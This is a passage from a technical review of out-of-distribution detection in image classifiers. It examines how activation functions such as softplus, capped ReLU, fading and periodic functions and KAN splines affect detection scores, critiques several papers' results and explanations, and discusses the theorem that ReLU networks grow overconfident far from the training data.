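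Sun and colleagues report that combining such a constant with ReAct improves detection, which they say validates their theory. The improvement could equally come from the mean activation that the constant introduces into the score.

Without the constant, an ordinary classifier probably violates the assumption. When a network trains with softmax and cross-entropy loss, the gradients of a unit's outgoing weights sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of these weights unchanged, while weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, moves the average towards zero. If every unit's outgoing weights average about zero over the classes, the sums of the weights for each class also average about zero, so they can't all be clearly positive. Sun and colleagues note that their main experiments do not require the condition, so ReAct's success does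 not depend on it. But their proof does not explain that success for the energy score of the original network.

The assumption of an equal δ is also hard to reconcile with their finding that OOD peaks occur at certain units. If the extra reduction varies between units, its effect on a logit depends on the individual weights. Suppose a class has weights of 3 and −1 on two units, and the cap lowers their activations by an extra 0.1 and 0.5 on OOD images. The weights have a positive sum, but the logit changes by an extra −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so it rises relative to the ID logit.

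Softplus has the same problem. An ID image usually activates units with large positive weights for its class, and softplus adds little to activations that are already high. Units with negative weights for that class are more likely to be near zero, where softplus adds the most. For example, suppose a class has weights of 1 and −1 on two units. An ID image with pre-activations of 3 and 0 gives a logit of 3 with ReLU and 3.049 − 0.693 = 2.356 with softplus at β = 1. An OOD image with pre-activations of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a logit of 0 with either function. Softplus raises every activation but reduces the gap between the two images' logits from 3 to 2.356.

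### The spread of the scores

A smaller gap between the average scores does not always make detection worse. If the scores of both groups are normal, then

AUROC = Φ((m_ID − m_OOD)/√(s_ID² + s_OOD²))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. Halving every score halves both the gap and the spread and leaves AUROC unchanged. Detection improves if the spread shrinks by a larger proportion than the gap does.

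Guglielmo and Masana found this pattern with their own method, ranked activation shift (RAS). RAS sorts the activations of each ID image and averages them by rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces each activation with the reference value of the same rank. If the profile is 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, an image with activations of 0.5, 4.0, 0 and 1.0 gets 0.3, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.8.

After this step, every image has the same set of activations and therefore the same mean activation. Images differ only in which units have which values. RAS nevertheless raised the energy score's AUROC in all eight combinations of network and dataset that Guglielmo and Masana tested. On ImageNet, it rose from 84.03% to 86.55% with ResNet-50 and from 59.36% to 84.86% with ConvNeXt-B. Classification accuracy barely changed. A detector can therefore improve even when an operation removes all differences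 in mean activation between ID and OOD images.

They also tested two partial versions to find out which changes matter. One only raises activations below the reference value for their rank, and the other only lowers activations above it. The table shows the change in the mean energy score on ID and OOD images, then the change in AUROC in points. The OOD figures are averages over several test sets.

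| ID dataset | Raise low: ID / OOD | AUROC | Lower high: ID / OOD | AUROC | Both: ID / OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.23 / +0.77 | +0.13 | −0.63 / −0.09 | +1.53 | −0.42 / +0.70 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.57 / +1.06 | +0.88 | −1.13 / −0.19 | +1.16 | −0.49 / +0.90 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.97 / +1.46 | +1.86 | −1.62 / −0.22 | +1.01 | −0.65 / +1.23 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +0.78 / +0.69 | +2.17 | −0.99 / −0.47 | +2.01 | −0.21 / +0.24 | +2.86 |

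Average AUROC rose in all twelve cases, but the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores shrank in eleven of them. The exception was raising low activations on ImageNet, which widened the gap by only 0.09. Even lowering high activations on the ResNet-50, the change most like ReAct, reduced ID scores more than OOD scores, whereas Sun and colleagues' theory predicts that a cap reduces OOD scores more. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the AUROC gains mainly to a narrower spread of scores in both groups.

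In the CIFAR-100 results, the full method reduced the gap from 3.54 to 2.15, or by 39%. The standard deviation fell from 3.75 to 1.84 on ID images and from 1.90 to 1.37 on OOD images, so the square root in the AUROC formula fell by 45%, more than the gap did. The formula therefore gives a higher AUROC with the method (82.6%) than without it (80.0%), close to the measured averages of 82.09% and 80.15%.

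Smoothing can also reduce the gap more than the spread, which makes detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as ID and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD, the full method reduced the gap by 43% and the combined spread by 31%, and AUROC fell by 2.97 points. Raising low activations without the rest of the method lowered AUROC by 1.52 points, because scores rose more on SVHN (0.99) than on CIFAR-10 (0.23).

RAS often raises low activations and VRA sets them to zero, but both methods replace values that vary from image to image with fixed ones. If that variation is mostly noise, removing it could help whether the new values are higher or lower.

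Softplus does this only in part, because it compresses small positive values but restores differences between negative ones. It could therefore improve detection by reducing the spread of the scores, even where it shrinks the gap between the mean scores for the two kinds of input, or it could add variation and make detection worse. Telling which happens requires the mean and standard deviation of the scores before and after the replacement, but Ji and colleagues report only AUROC and FPR95.

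## Replacing ReLU with softplus in trained networks

In March 2024, Ji and colleagues released an experiment on a method they call ActFun. The experiment appears to be the only direct test of whether replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained network improves OOD detection. Average FPR95 fell by 0.03 to 16.96 points for every combination of network and score in their results tables. The improvement is large on one of the two networks, but neither of the explanations they stress most fits the results well.

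### The two networks and the cleaned test sets

Both networks are ImageNet classifiers. One is BiT, and its ReLU results closely match those of the 101-layer version that Wang and colleagues tested. Ji and colleagues call the other VGG but cite RepVGG, a later redesign of that architecture. Their results are consistent with the citation. With ReLU, the energy score has an AUROC of 84.11% on iNaturalist and 74.94% on Textures, close to the 83.92% and 74.53% that Wang and colleagues measured on RepVGG-B3. The network is therefore different from VGG-16, on which Xu and colleagues found that capping activations made detection worse.

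The test images come from five familiar OOD sets. Ji and colleagues first removed images that show one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At least five people judged each image, and it was removed only if a substantial majority agreed that it showed one of these classes.

This rule probably leaves many ID images in the five OOD sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets, including four of these five, and found far more ID content than Ji and colleagues removed.

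| Test set | Images before cleaning | Images after cleaning | Share removed | ID share in the 400-image samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 5,253 | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 1,933 | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 9,905 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Places | 10,000 | 9,449 | 5.5% | 59.5% |
| SUN | 10,000 | 9,579 | 4.2% | – |

Part of the difference arises because Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as ID if any object from an ImageNet class is visible, even in the background. But some of the overlap is obvious, since Places has whole categories, such as hayfield and cornfield, that match the ImageNet classes for hay and corn.

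By this stricter count, about 57% of the cleaned Places images still contain an ID object. With softplus, ReAct on BiT accepts only 42.70% of the cleaned images, so it must reject some that contain ID objects, and these rejections improve its FPR95. FPR95 on Places is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector works.

### Results

The table gives averages over the five cleaned sets.

| Network | Score | FPR95, ReLU | FPR95, softplus | AUROC, ReLU | AUROC, softplus |
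|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | GradNorm | 62.17% | 53.23% | 79.09% | 82.99% |
| BiT | ReAct | 49.70% | 42.85% | 85.50% | 87.65% |
| BiT | Mahalanobis | 60.67% | 56.18% | 83.30% | 84.66% |
| BiT | Energy | 75.42% | 72.92% | 80.27% | 81.27% |
| BiT | Maximum logit | 75.35% | 72.75% | 80.66% | 81.52% |
| BiT | Maximum softmax probability | 77.53% | 76.19% | 77.78% | 77.85% |
| RepVGG | GradNorm | 96.44% | 90.48% | 49.35% | 67.77% |
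| RepVGG | Energy | 82.60% | 65.67% | 75.65% | 80.73% |
| RepVGG | ReAct | 82.17% | 65.21% | 76.27% | 81.15% |
| RepVGG | Maximum logit | 76.53% | 63.56% | 77.06% | 81.21% |
| RepVGG | Maximum softmax probability | 73.12% | 65.05% | 78.22% | 80.73% |
| RepVGG | KL-matching | 67.40% | 67.37% | 80.45% | 80.56% |

(The original table prints the fall for energy on BiT as 3.50 points, but its own values give 2.50.)

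The ReLU and softplus figures both come from the cleaned images, so the cleaning does not account for these gains. Every FPR95 on ImageNet-O corresponds to a whole number of images out of 1,933, the size of the cleaned set. For example, the 96.22% for energy on BiT with ReLU is 1,860 images.

Leftover ID images do not explain the gains either. iNaturalist is the cleanest of the sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, yet FPR95 falls the most there in nine of the twelve rows. For energy on RepVGG, it falls by 25.18 points on iNaturalist, 19.44 on Places and 2.48 on ImageNet-O, the smallest drop.

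The abstract leads with the 18.42-point rise in AUROC for GradNorm on RepVGG, but GradNorm started at 49.35%, which is no better than guessing. *GEN* (2023), which proposes a different detector, reports a similar average of 52.98% for GradNorm on RepVGG with ReLU, on a partly different group of test sets. Even with softplus, GradNorm is almost 13 points behind every other score on RepVGG and accepts 90.48% of the OOD images.

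The introduction to Ji and colleagues' paper overstates this result. One sentence combines GradNorm's rise in AUROC from 49.35% to 67.77% with the energy detector's fall in FPR95 from 82.6% to 65.67%, as if a single detector had achieved both. The list of contributions also describes 16.93 points as the minimum fall in FPR95, although it is the second largest of the twelve.

On RepVGG, the lower a score's AUROC was with ReLU, the more it gained from softplus. After the replacement, the five scores other than GradNorm have AUROCs between 80.56% and 81.21%, close to the 80.45% that KL-matching had with ReLU. If the best score is chosen for each activation function, FPR95 falls from 67.40% (KL-matching with ReLU) to 63.56% (maximum logit with softplus), a useful improvement but much smaller than the 16.93 points for energy. On BiT, the same comparison gives a fall of 6.85 points, and ReAct is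 the best score with both activation functions.

Ji and colleagues list nine scores in their method, but each results table covers only six. Both tables omit the residual score and ViM, and the RepVGG table also omits Mahalanobis, while the BiT table omits KL-matching. ViM is the most important omission because it had the highest average AUROC on both networks in the tests by Wang and colleagues. On the three image sets used in both papers (Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O), ViM with plain ReLU averages 90.7% on BiT, while the best reported softplus result is 89.6%, for Mahalanobis. On RepVGG, ViM with ReLU averages 87.3% and the best softplus result is 80.0%, for KL-matching. The image sets differ slightly because of the cleaning, but not by enough to explain a seven-point gap, so on RepVGG, changing the score would help far more than changing the activation function.

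### Skewed activations as an explanation

Ji and colleagues claim that softplus helps because OOD activations are skewed, but they did not measure activations in either network. The claim can therefore only be tested indirectly, for example with their results for ReAct, which caps high activations. On RepVGG, ReAct lowered the energy score's FPR95 only from 82.60% to 82.17%, while softplus lowered it to 65.67%. If a long right tail were the problem, ReAct should have lowered the FPR95 much more.

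Ji and colleagues do not say where they set the cap, so it may have been too high to have an effect, but other researchers' results make this defence less convincing. Wang and colleagues capped RepVGG's activations at the 99th percentile of ID values, and the average AUROC of the energy score fell from 76.36% to 49.14%. *GEN* also took the cap from training data and reports a fall from 76.29% to 65.42%. A cap set separately for each image, at a high percentile of that image's own activations, raised AUROC by 1.3 points. These experiments do not rule out a better cap in between, but they suggest that RepVGG's highest activations help to identify ID images, contrary to the skewness account.

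In a second test, on BiT, adding ReAct's cap lowered the FPR95 of the energy score by 25.7 points with ReLU and by 30.1 points with softplus. If softplus corrected the same high activations as ReAct, the cap would have helped less with softplus than with ReLU. The two changes therefore seem to act on different things, as their formulas suggest.

Neither test is conclusive. ReAct caps activations only in the last hidden layer, and skewed activations in earlier layers might respond to softplus in a way no one has worked out. Measuring the skewness of each layer's activations before and after the replacement would show whether that happens and require no new training.

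### GradNorm does not use the slope of the activation function

For GradNorm, Ji and colleagues offer a separate explanation, which is that softplus has a more consistent gradient than ReLU and that gradient-based scores benefit from this. But the standard version of GradNorm never uses the slope of the activation function.

The derivation of its two factors shows why. If f_c is the logit of class c, the divergence between the uniform distribution over the C classes and the softmax output is

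D = log Σ_j e^(f_j) − (1/C) Σ_j f_j − log C

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

∂D/∂f_c = p_c − 1/C

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c. The derivative with respect to the weight that connects penultimate activation a_i to class c is therefore

∂D/∂w_ic = a_i (p_c − 1/C)

The absolute values sum to the total size of the activations, Σ|a_i|, multiplied by the distance of the prediction from uniform, Σ|p_c − 1/C|. Both factors come from the ordinary forward pass. The last layer's weights come after the final activation function, so the calculation does not backpropagate through a ReLU or a softplus.

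One could also compute GradNorm from the weights of earlier layers, in which case the slope would matter. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* tested this on BiT and reported an average FPR95 of 54.70% with the last layer alone, 69.35% with every layer and 73.52% with only the first block. Ji and colleagues almost certainly used the last layer too, because their ReLU results for GradNorm nearly match those in *GEN*, which describes the score as the same product. On iNaturalist, for example, the two papers report 53.33% and 53.40% for RepVGG.

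A change in the first factor is a more plausible cause. On some networks, OOD images have larger activations than ID images, so this factor ranks them the wrong way round. *GEN* gives an extreme case on Swin, a transformer, where the size of the activations alone had an AUROC of 4.05% on iNaturalist, so the OOD images almost always had the larger sum. RepVGG may have a milder form of the same problem, since GradNorm is near chance on it while the maximum softmax probability, which ignores the size of the activations, reaches 78.22%.

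Softplus would weaken a misleading first factor by adding a similar amount to every image's activation sum. Suppose an ID image has activations that sum to 800 and a second factor of 1.8, while an OOD image has 1,200 and 1.4. GradNorm gives the ID image 1,440 and the OOD image 1,680, which is the wrong order. If softplus raises each of 2,500 activations by 0.4, the sums become 1,800 and 2,200. If the probabilities stay the same, the scores become 3,240 and 3,080, so the ID image now scores higher.

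This explanation fits RepVGG, where GradNorm's AUROC rose towards those of the other scores without reaching them, but it fits BiT less well. On a BiT network with slightly different weights, the first factor alone had an average AUROC of 74.65%, the second had 81.66% and their product had 86.31%. The size of the activations was useful there, so weakening its influence should have lowered GradNorm's AUROC, but softplus raised it by 3.90 points. A control that keeps ReLU and adds a constant to the first factor would help to test the explanation by showing how much of the gain appears without smoothing.

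### Logit range and normalization

Ji and colleagues attribute the gains for energy and maximum softmax probability to an expanded range of logits and more informative probabilities, but they report no logits. Results in *GEN* suggest that a wider range alone can worsen detection. On Swin, doubling every logit lowered the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 87.58% to 81.85%, and halving every logit raised it to 88.51%.

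Rescaling the logits cannot fully explain the effect of softplus. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not change how images rank by their largest logit, so it cannot change the AUROC of the maximum logit. On RepVGG, however, replacing ReLU with softplus raised this AUROC from 77.06% to 81.21%, so it must have changed the ranking.

The logit-based scores changed much more on RepVGG than on BiT, possibly because the two networks normalize their values differently. BiT uses GroupNorm, which recomputes its statistics for each input and so removes any increase shared by all the channels in a group. RepVGG uses BatchNorm with statistics stored from the ReLU network, so replacing ReLU with softplus probably disturbs it more.

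It is unclear why such a disturbance would help detection, but recomputing RepVGG's stored statistics on ID images with softplus in place would narrow down the cause. If the improvement then disappeared, it came from the shifted means rather than from smoothing itself.

### The effect of β

Ji and colleagues also vary β for the ViM, KL-matching, residual and Mahalanobis scores. If a score does best at a large β, it works best with little smoothing.

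As β rises, the FPR95 of ViM falls and its AUROC improves or stays level. The FPR95 of KL-matching also falls, while its AUROC stays about the same. For residual and Mahalanobis, FPR95 rises with β. Smoothing therefore seems to help these two scores, which measure distances between activations, while ViM and KL-matching do better with little smoothing. This matches the result for KL-matching on RepVGG, where replacing ReLU with softplus changed FPR95 by only 0.03 points.

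Ji and colleagues reverse the meaning of β in two places when they interpret their results. They attribute ViM's improvement at high β to a "milder slope", although the bend in softplus becomes sharper as β rises. They then suggest that over-smoothing may cause the residual score's errors at high β, where smoothing is weakest. In the passage on Mahalanobis, they correctly say that larger values are closer to ReLU. They also confuse the residual score with skip connections, the shortcuts between layers in a residual network.

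For Mahalanobis, they reasonably suggest that activations fit the score's assumption of Gaussian clusters less well as softplus approaches ReLU. But softplus clearly reduces the skewness of a standard normal unit only when β is about 2 or less, so this explanation probably requires heavy smoothing.

The trend for ViM is harder to explain. ViM combines the residual and energy, and it gets worse with more smoothing even though the residual improves and energy improves in both tables. One possible cause is the constant that balances the two parts. Wang and colleagues multiplied this constant by various factors and found that detection was generally best at its original value. If softplus changes the logits and the residual by different proportions, a constant calculated for the ReLU network would give the wrong balance. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they recalculated the constant or the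 class means for Mahalanobis.

They also do not report which β they used for the two results tables. They recommend tuning β separately for each score but do not mention a separate set of images for tuning. If they chose the best β for each score on the test images, the uniform improvement in the tables is less impressive than it looks. A very large β reproduces the ReLU network almost exactly, so a search that includes large values can hardly do worse than ReLU.

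### Missing measurements and later work

Wang and colleagues report that, with ReLU, BiT correctly classifies 81.30% of ImageNet validation images and RepVGG 80.52%. Ji and colleagues do not report either network's accuracy after replacing ReLU with softplus. If accuracy fell sharply, a user could still classify with the original network and run a softplus copy only for detection, which would take roughly twice the computation.

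The test used one set of weights for each architecture. Repeating it on the same weights would give the same result, but other weights might give a different one. *GEN* compared two sets of weights for BiT and found that GradNorm's AUROC on iNaturalist was 86.13% with one and 90.45% with the other. That difference of 4.32 points is close to the 4.55 points that softplus added on the same dataset. On Textures and ImageNet-O, however, the two sets differed by less than a point, while softplus added 2.92 and 5.47 points, so the choice of weights probably doesn't fully explain the improvement for BiT.

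There are no results for networks trained on CIFAR. Such results would be a good test of the skewness account, which predicts little improvement on CIFAR networks like those Guglielmo and Masana measured. There is also no comparison with a true average over noisy images.

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment or used ActFun for detection in a later paper. The manuscript by Ji and colleagues has an IEEE journal header, but the dblp bibliography lists it as a preprint.

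In the closest later work, Hu and Balestriero smooth the ReLUs of trained networks for other purposes. They report better "out-of-distribution" performance, by which they mean accuracy after transferring a network to a new dataset, not the detection of unfamiliar images. Accuracy on corrupted and deliberately altered images also rose, by a relative 11.76% for a ResNet-18 and 348.44% for a ResNet-50. The size of the second gain implies that the ResNet-50's accuracy was very low to begin with. These results come from their combination of softplus and Swish, not from softplus alone.

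## Inputs far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. Smoothing cannot fix this overconfidence, because most pre-activations for very distant inputs are far from zero, where softplus and ReLU are almost identical.

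### Why confidence approaches 100%

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear as well. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region l, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = V_l x + a_l

Each row of the matrix V_l belongs to one class. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which should hold for nearly any trained network. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, multiplying x by a growing factor α makes the softmax probability of one class approach 1.

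The proof first shows that the ray αx eventually stays in a single region as α grows. The regions are convex, so the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore can't return, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. There, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row for that class, so each logit changes at the constant rate v_k·x. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, which brings the softmax probability of that class close to 1. Two classes can tie for the highest rate, but only in a vanishingly small share of directions.

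For example, suppose a classifier has one input and two classes. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1 for class A and between 2 and 3 for class B, and the logits are

f_A = ReLU(2 − x) and f_B = ReLU(x − 1)

The table gives the confidence in class B and the energy score, first with ReLU and then with softplus (β = 1) in its place.

| x | Confidence, ReLU | Confidence, softplus | Energy score, ReLU | Energy score, softplus |
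|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 65.0% | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 86.0% | 2.13 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 9.00 | 9.00 |

Both classifiers are more confident at x = 10 than anywhere in the training data. The same happens on the other side, where they assign x = −7 to class A with 99.99% confidence. Dividing all logits by a constant only moves the problem farther from the training data. With a divisor of 10, the ReLU classifier reaches 99.99% confidence at x = 91.

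Hein and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no method that works on the classifier's output can recognize these inputs. If every logit fell along a ray, but at different rates, confidence would approach 100% but the energy score would drop, correctly marking the input as OOD. Ordinary classifiers are unlikely to behave this way. The weights from each penultimate unit usually average about zero over the classes, so the logits' rates of change also add up to about zero. The highest rate is therefore positive unless all the rates are equal, and the energy score rises without limit.

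### Softplus and GELU networks have the same limit

The agreement at x = 10 extends to networks of any depth. Replacing ReLU with softplus introduces error that builds up across layers, but it changes each logit by at most a constant C, however far the input is from the training data. The gap between the top logit and the others therefore changes by at most 2C, so it still grows without limit, as it does in the ReLU network. A smaller β makes C larger, which can only delay this growth.

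This reasoning also applies to a network trained with softplus from the start, as long as a ReLU network with the same weights would meet the theorem's condition. It applies to GELU and SiLU because they also stay within a fixed distance of ReLU.

A single GELU unit might suggest otherwise, since its output grows on one side and approaches zero on the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show why a network behaves differently. Two GELU units whose input weights have opposite signs add up to

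GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2)

where erf, the error function, rises from −1 to 1. The sum is 2.99 at both x = 3 and x = −3, and further out it is almost exactly |x|.

They also trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The input weights were positive for 34 units and negative for 30, so the output grew in both directions. It was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct value at both points is 40,000. Of 15 networks, trained from three random starts at each of five widths, 14 grew on both sides. In the other network, every input weight was positive, and the output flattened out on the left. A classifier that flattened out like this would violate the theorem's condition on that side, because all its logits would change at the same rate of zero. These experiments concern curve fitting and did not measure OOD detection.

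### Bounded functions

Sigmoid and tanh level off for large positive and large negative inputs, and so does a capped ReLU, which ReAct applies in the last hidden layer. Bounding that layer alone is enough to bound the logits. *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds* (2024) reports that *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that tanh networks approach a constant far from the origin, whereas ReLU networks approach a linear function.

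A cap can stop the score of a distant input from rising, but it doesn't make the score fall, so the constant prediction can still be confident. In the two-class example, capping both units at 1 holds the confidence at 73.1% for every x above 2, and capping them at 5 holds it at 99.3% for every x above 6. With the lower cap, x = 10 gets the same logits as the training input x = 2, so any score that uses only the logits is the same for both.

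Bounded functions can also slow training. Sigmoid and tanh are nearly flat away from zero, so units with large pre-activations learn slowly. Adding a cap after training avoids this problem but can reduce accuracy if the cap is too low.

### Functions that fade to zero

A radial basis function (RBF) network uses bell-shaped units, each centred on a training point, which respond only to nearby inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that its class probabilities become nearly equal once an input is far enough from every training point. They give the required distance r as

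r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where K is the number of classes, ε is the allowed deviation from equal probabilities, γ sets how narrow the bells are and A measures how much the output weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, r is about 2.5. Every input at least that far from the training data gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, built similar behaviour into an activation function. They started from Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose predictions return to a default value far from the data, and worked out which activation functions would make a very wide network behave similarly. One of these, Matérn-3/2, is proportional to

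z e^(−√3 z) for z > 0, and 0 otherwise

The activation function peaks at z = 0.58 and falls below 1% of its peak value by z = 5. If all the pre-activations in the last hidden layer become large in magnitude, the activations approach zero and the logits approach the final layer's biases.

To test these functions, they added a 512-unit layer to GoogLeNet, an already trained image classifier, and trained only this layer and the final one. They used images from five CIFAR-10 classes for training and the other five classes as unknowns. In the table, ERF is an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The last column gives a typical confidence for each function, converted from its average log score on the unknown classes.

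| Function in the added layer | Accuracy, known classes | Typical confidence, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 97.3% | 100% |
| ERF | 97.5% | 95% |
| Sine | 97.2% | 84% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 97.3% | 67% |
| RBF | 97.3% | 64% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 97.4% | 62% |

The functions that fade to zero kept ReLU's accuracy and were much less confident on unknown classes, though their 62% confidence was still far above the 20% of a uniform guess. ERF improved much less, as expected, because it is bounded but does not fade to zero. The figure for ReLU exaggerates the problem, because the average log score becomes infinite if the computer rounds even one confidence to exactly 1. ReLU was much less confident on some of the unknown images. The frozen layers probably came from a network trained on all ten classes, which would make the unknown classes easier to separate than truly new ones.

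Networks with fading activation functions can be hard to train, because the functions' output and slope are close to zero for most pre-activations. Meronen and colleagues report that a suitable learning rate usually solved this. But training failed with two functions that jump at zero, giving accuracies of 37.6% and 21.7% on the known classes.

### Periodic functions

When every activation fades, different networks trained on the same data also end up agreeing far from it. This is a problem for Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible sets of weights and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, therefore tried functions such as √2 sin(z), which never fade. If a unit's constant b is equally likely to take any value between −π and π, averaging over b gives

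E[2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b)] = cos(w(x − x′))

Before training, the relationship between the outputs at x and x′ depends only on the distance between them, so the model behaves the same way in every part of the input space. After training, the networks give similar outputs near the data and different outputs elsewhere. A single sine network lacks this safeguard because its logits keep oscillating far from the data.

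In one experiment, researchers trained the last layers of a GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 and used the variance of the predicted probabilities across 30 sampled sets of weights as the detection score.

| Function | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| RBF (fading) | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Matérn-3/2 (fading) | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Sine, matched to RBF | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Sine, matched to Matérn-3/2 | 98.1% | 96.5% |

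Sine improved detection of SVHN house numbers but worsened detection of CIFAR-100. The fading RBF did practically as well on SVHN without this decline, so the experiment gives little reason to choose a periodic function. Meronen and colleagues argue that CIFAR-100 is not strictly OOD because its images look so similar to those in CIFAR-10. However, its classes are different, so the lower AUROC would matter to a user who needs to detect new classes.

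When researchers tested the fading and periodic models on rotated handwritten digits, the models' average confidence never fell below about 55%, even where accuracy was below 20%. The researchers also found periodic networks harder to train, and needed relatively many hidden units because their approximate methods often misjudged the uncertainty in b.

The theorem's conclusion can still hold for an activation function with a periodic part. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* introduced Snake, z + sin²(az), which adds a wave to a straight line. Snake stays within 1 of that line, so a Snake network stays within a fixed distance of a linear classifier, whose confidence approaches 100% unless the linear parts of its logits cancel. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) also found in experiments that training often pushed Snake's frequency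 a as high as possible instead of to the correct value.

### Spline functions

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate function for every connection instead of using one fixed activation function. Each function is a spline, here a weighted sum of many narrow bumps. A training example changes only the weights of the bumps near its own value.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, use the changes that training makes to a KAN as a record of where the training data lay. They make two identical KANs and train only one. For a new input, they compare the outputs of each learned function in the two copies and take the median difference as the score. If the input falls where there was no training data, training has barely changed the bumps that make up the functions there, so the score is close to zero.

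Each function receives only one feature, so a single KAN misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Canevaro and colleagues therefore split the training data into clusters, train a KAN on each and keep the highest score. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 46.08% with one cluster to 94.12% with ten. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 93.37%. On CIFAR-100, the KAN detector averaged 83.44%, almost the same as the best earlier method (83.36%). It did well on far-OOD sets (86.57%) but reached only 77.17% on near-OOD sets, where several older methods exceeded 80%.

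The KANs work on features from an ordinary ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 still classifies the images, so accuracy stays at 95.06%, compared with about 94.50% when a KAN is the classifier. The main drawback is speed, as the detector takes 2.2 milliseconds per image and a nearest-neighbour score takes 0.2.

### Whether ordinary images are far away

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image multiplied by a large enough number is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise by larger and larger factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the values to the allowed range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. But at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values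 in a clipped image are at the maximum, so the image is almost entirely white, unlike most OOD test images.

The same network was overconfident on ordinary OOD images, but its confidence was not close to 100%. It averaged between 73.8% and 80.0% on four OOD sets, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to have low confidence on noise images, including some altered, within a limit, to raise its confidence as much as possible. The table uses confidence as the detection score.

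| OOD set | Average confidence, normal training | AUROC, normal training | AUROC, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80.0% | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 75.7% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 87.2% | 85.8% |

Noise training greatly reduced the problem with scaled noise. The median factor rose to 45.3, and after the cut-off only 3.4% of the images had a confidence above 95%. However, better behaviour far from the data does not guarantee better detection of unfamiliar objects. Noise training improved detection of house numbers, made no difference for CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, and slightly worsened detection of classrooms.

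Measurements inside networks also suggest that most OOD images are not far from the training data. The theorem describes inputs whose activations grow without limit, but on the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guan and colleagues found lower mean activations for OOD images than for ID images. Kang and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found on eight datasets that as inputs became less familiar, the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards the constant that would minimize the average training loss. Normalization is one possible reason. GroupNorm's statistics depend on the input, so a network that uses it, such as BiT, is not piecewise linear and the theorem does not cover it.

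The theorem matters more when inputs have no natural limit. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), one input is time, and predictions reached their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last observation. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found that fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while two nonparametric methods stayed near 50%.

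Canevaro and colleagues tested the detection of large inputs by multiplying one measurement in the records of intensive-care patients. Even when the factor was 1,000, detectors that used hidden features did better than KL-matching, which uses only the class probabilities. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 87.5% and the KAN detector 89.8%, compared with 72.1% for KL-matching.
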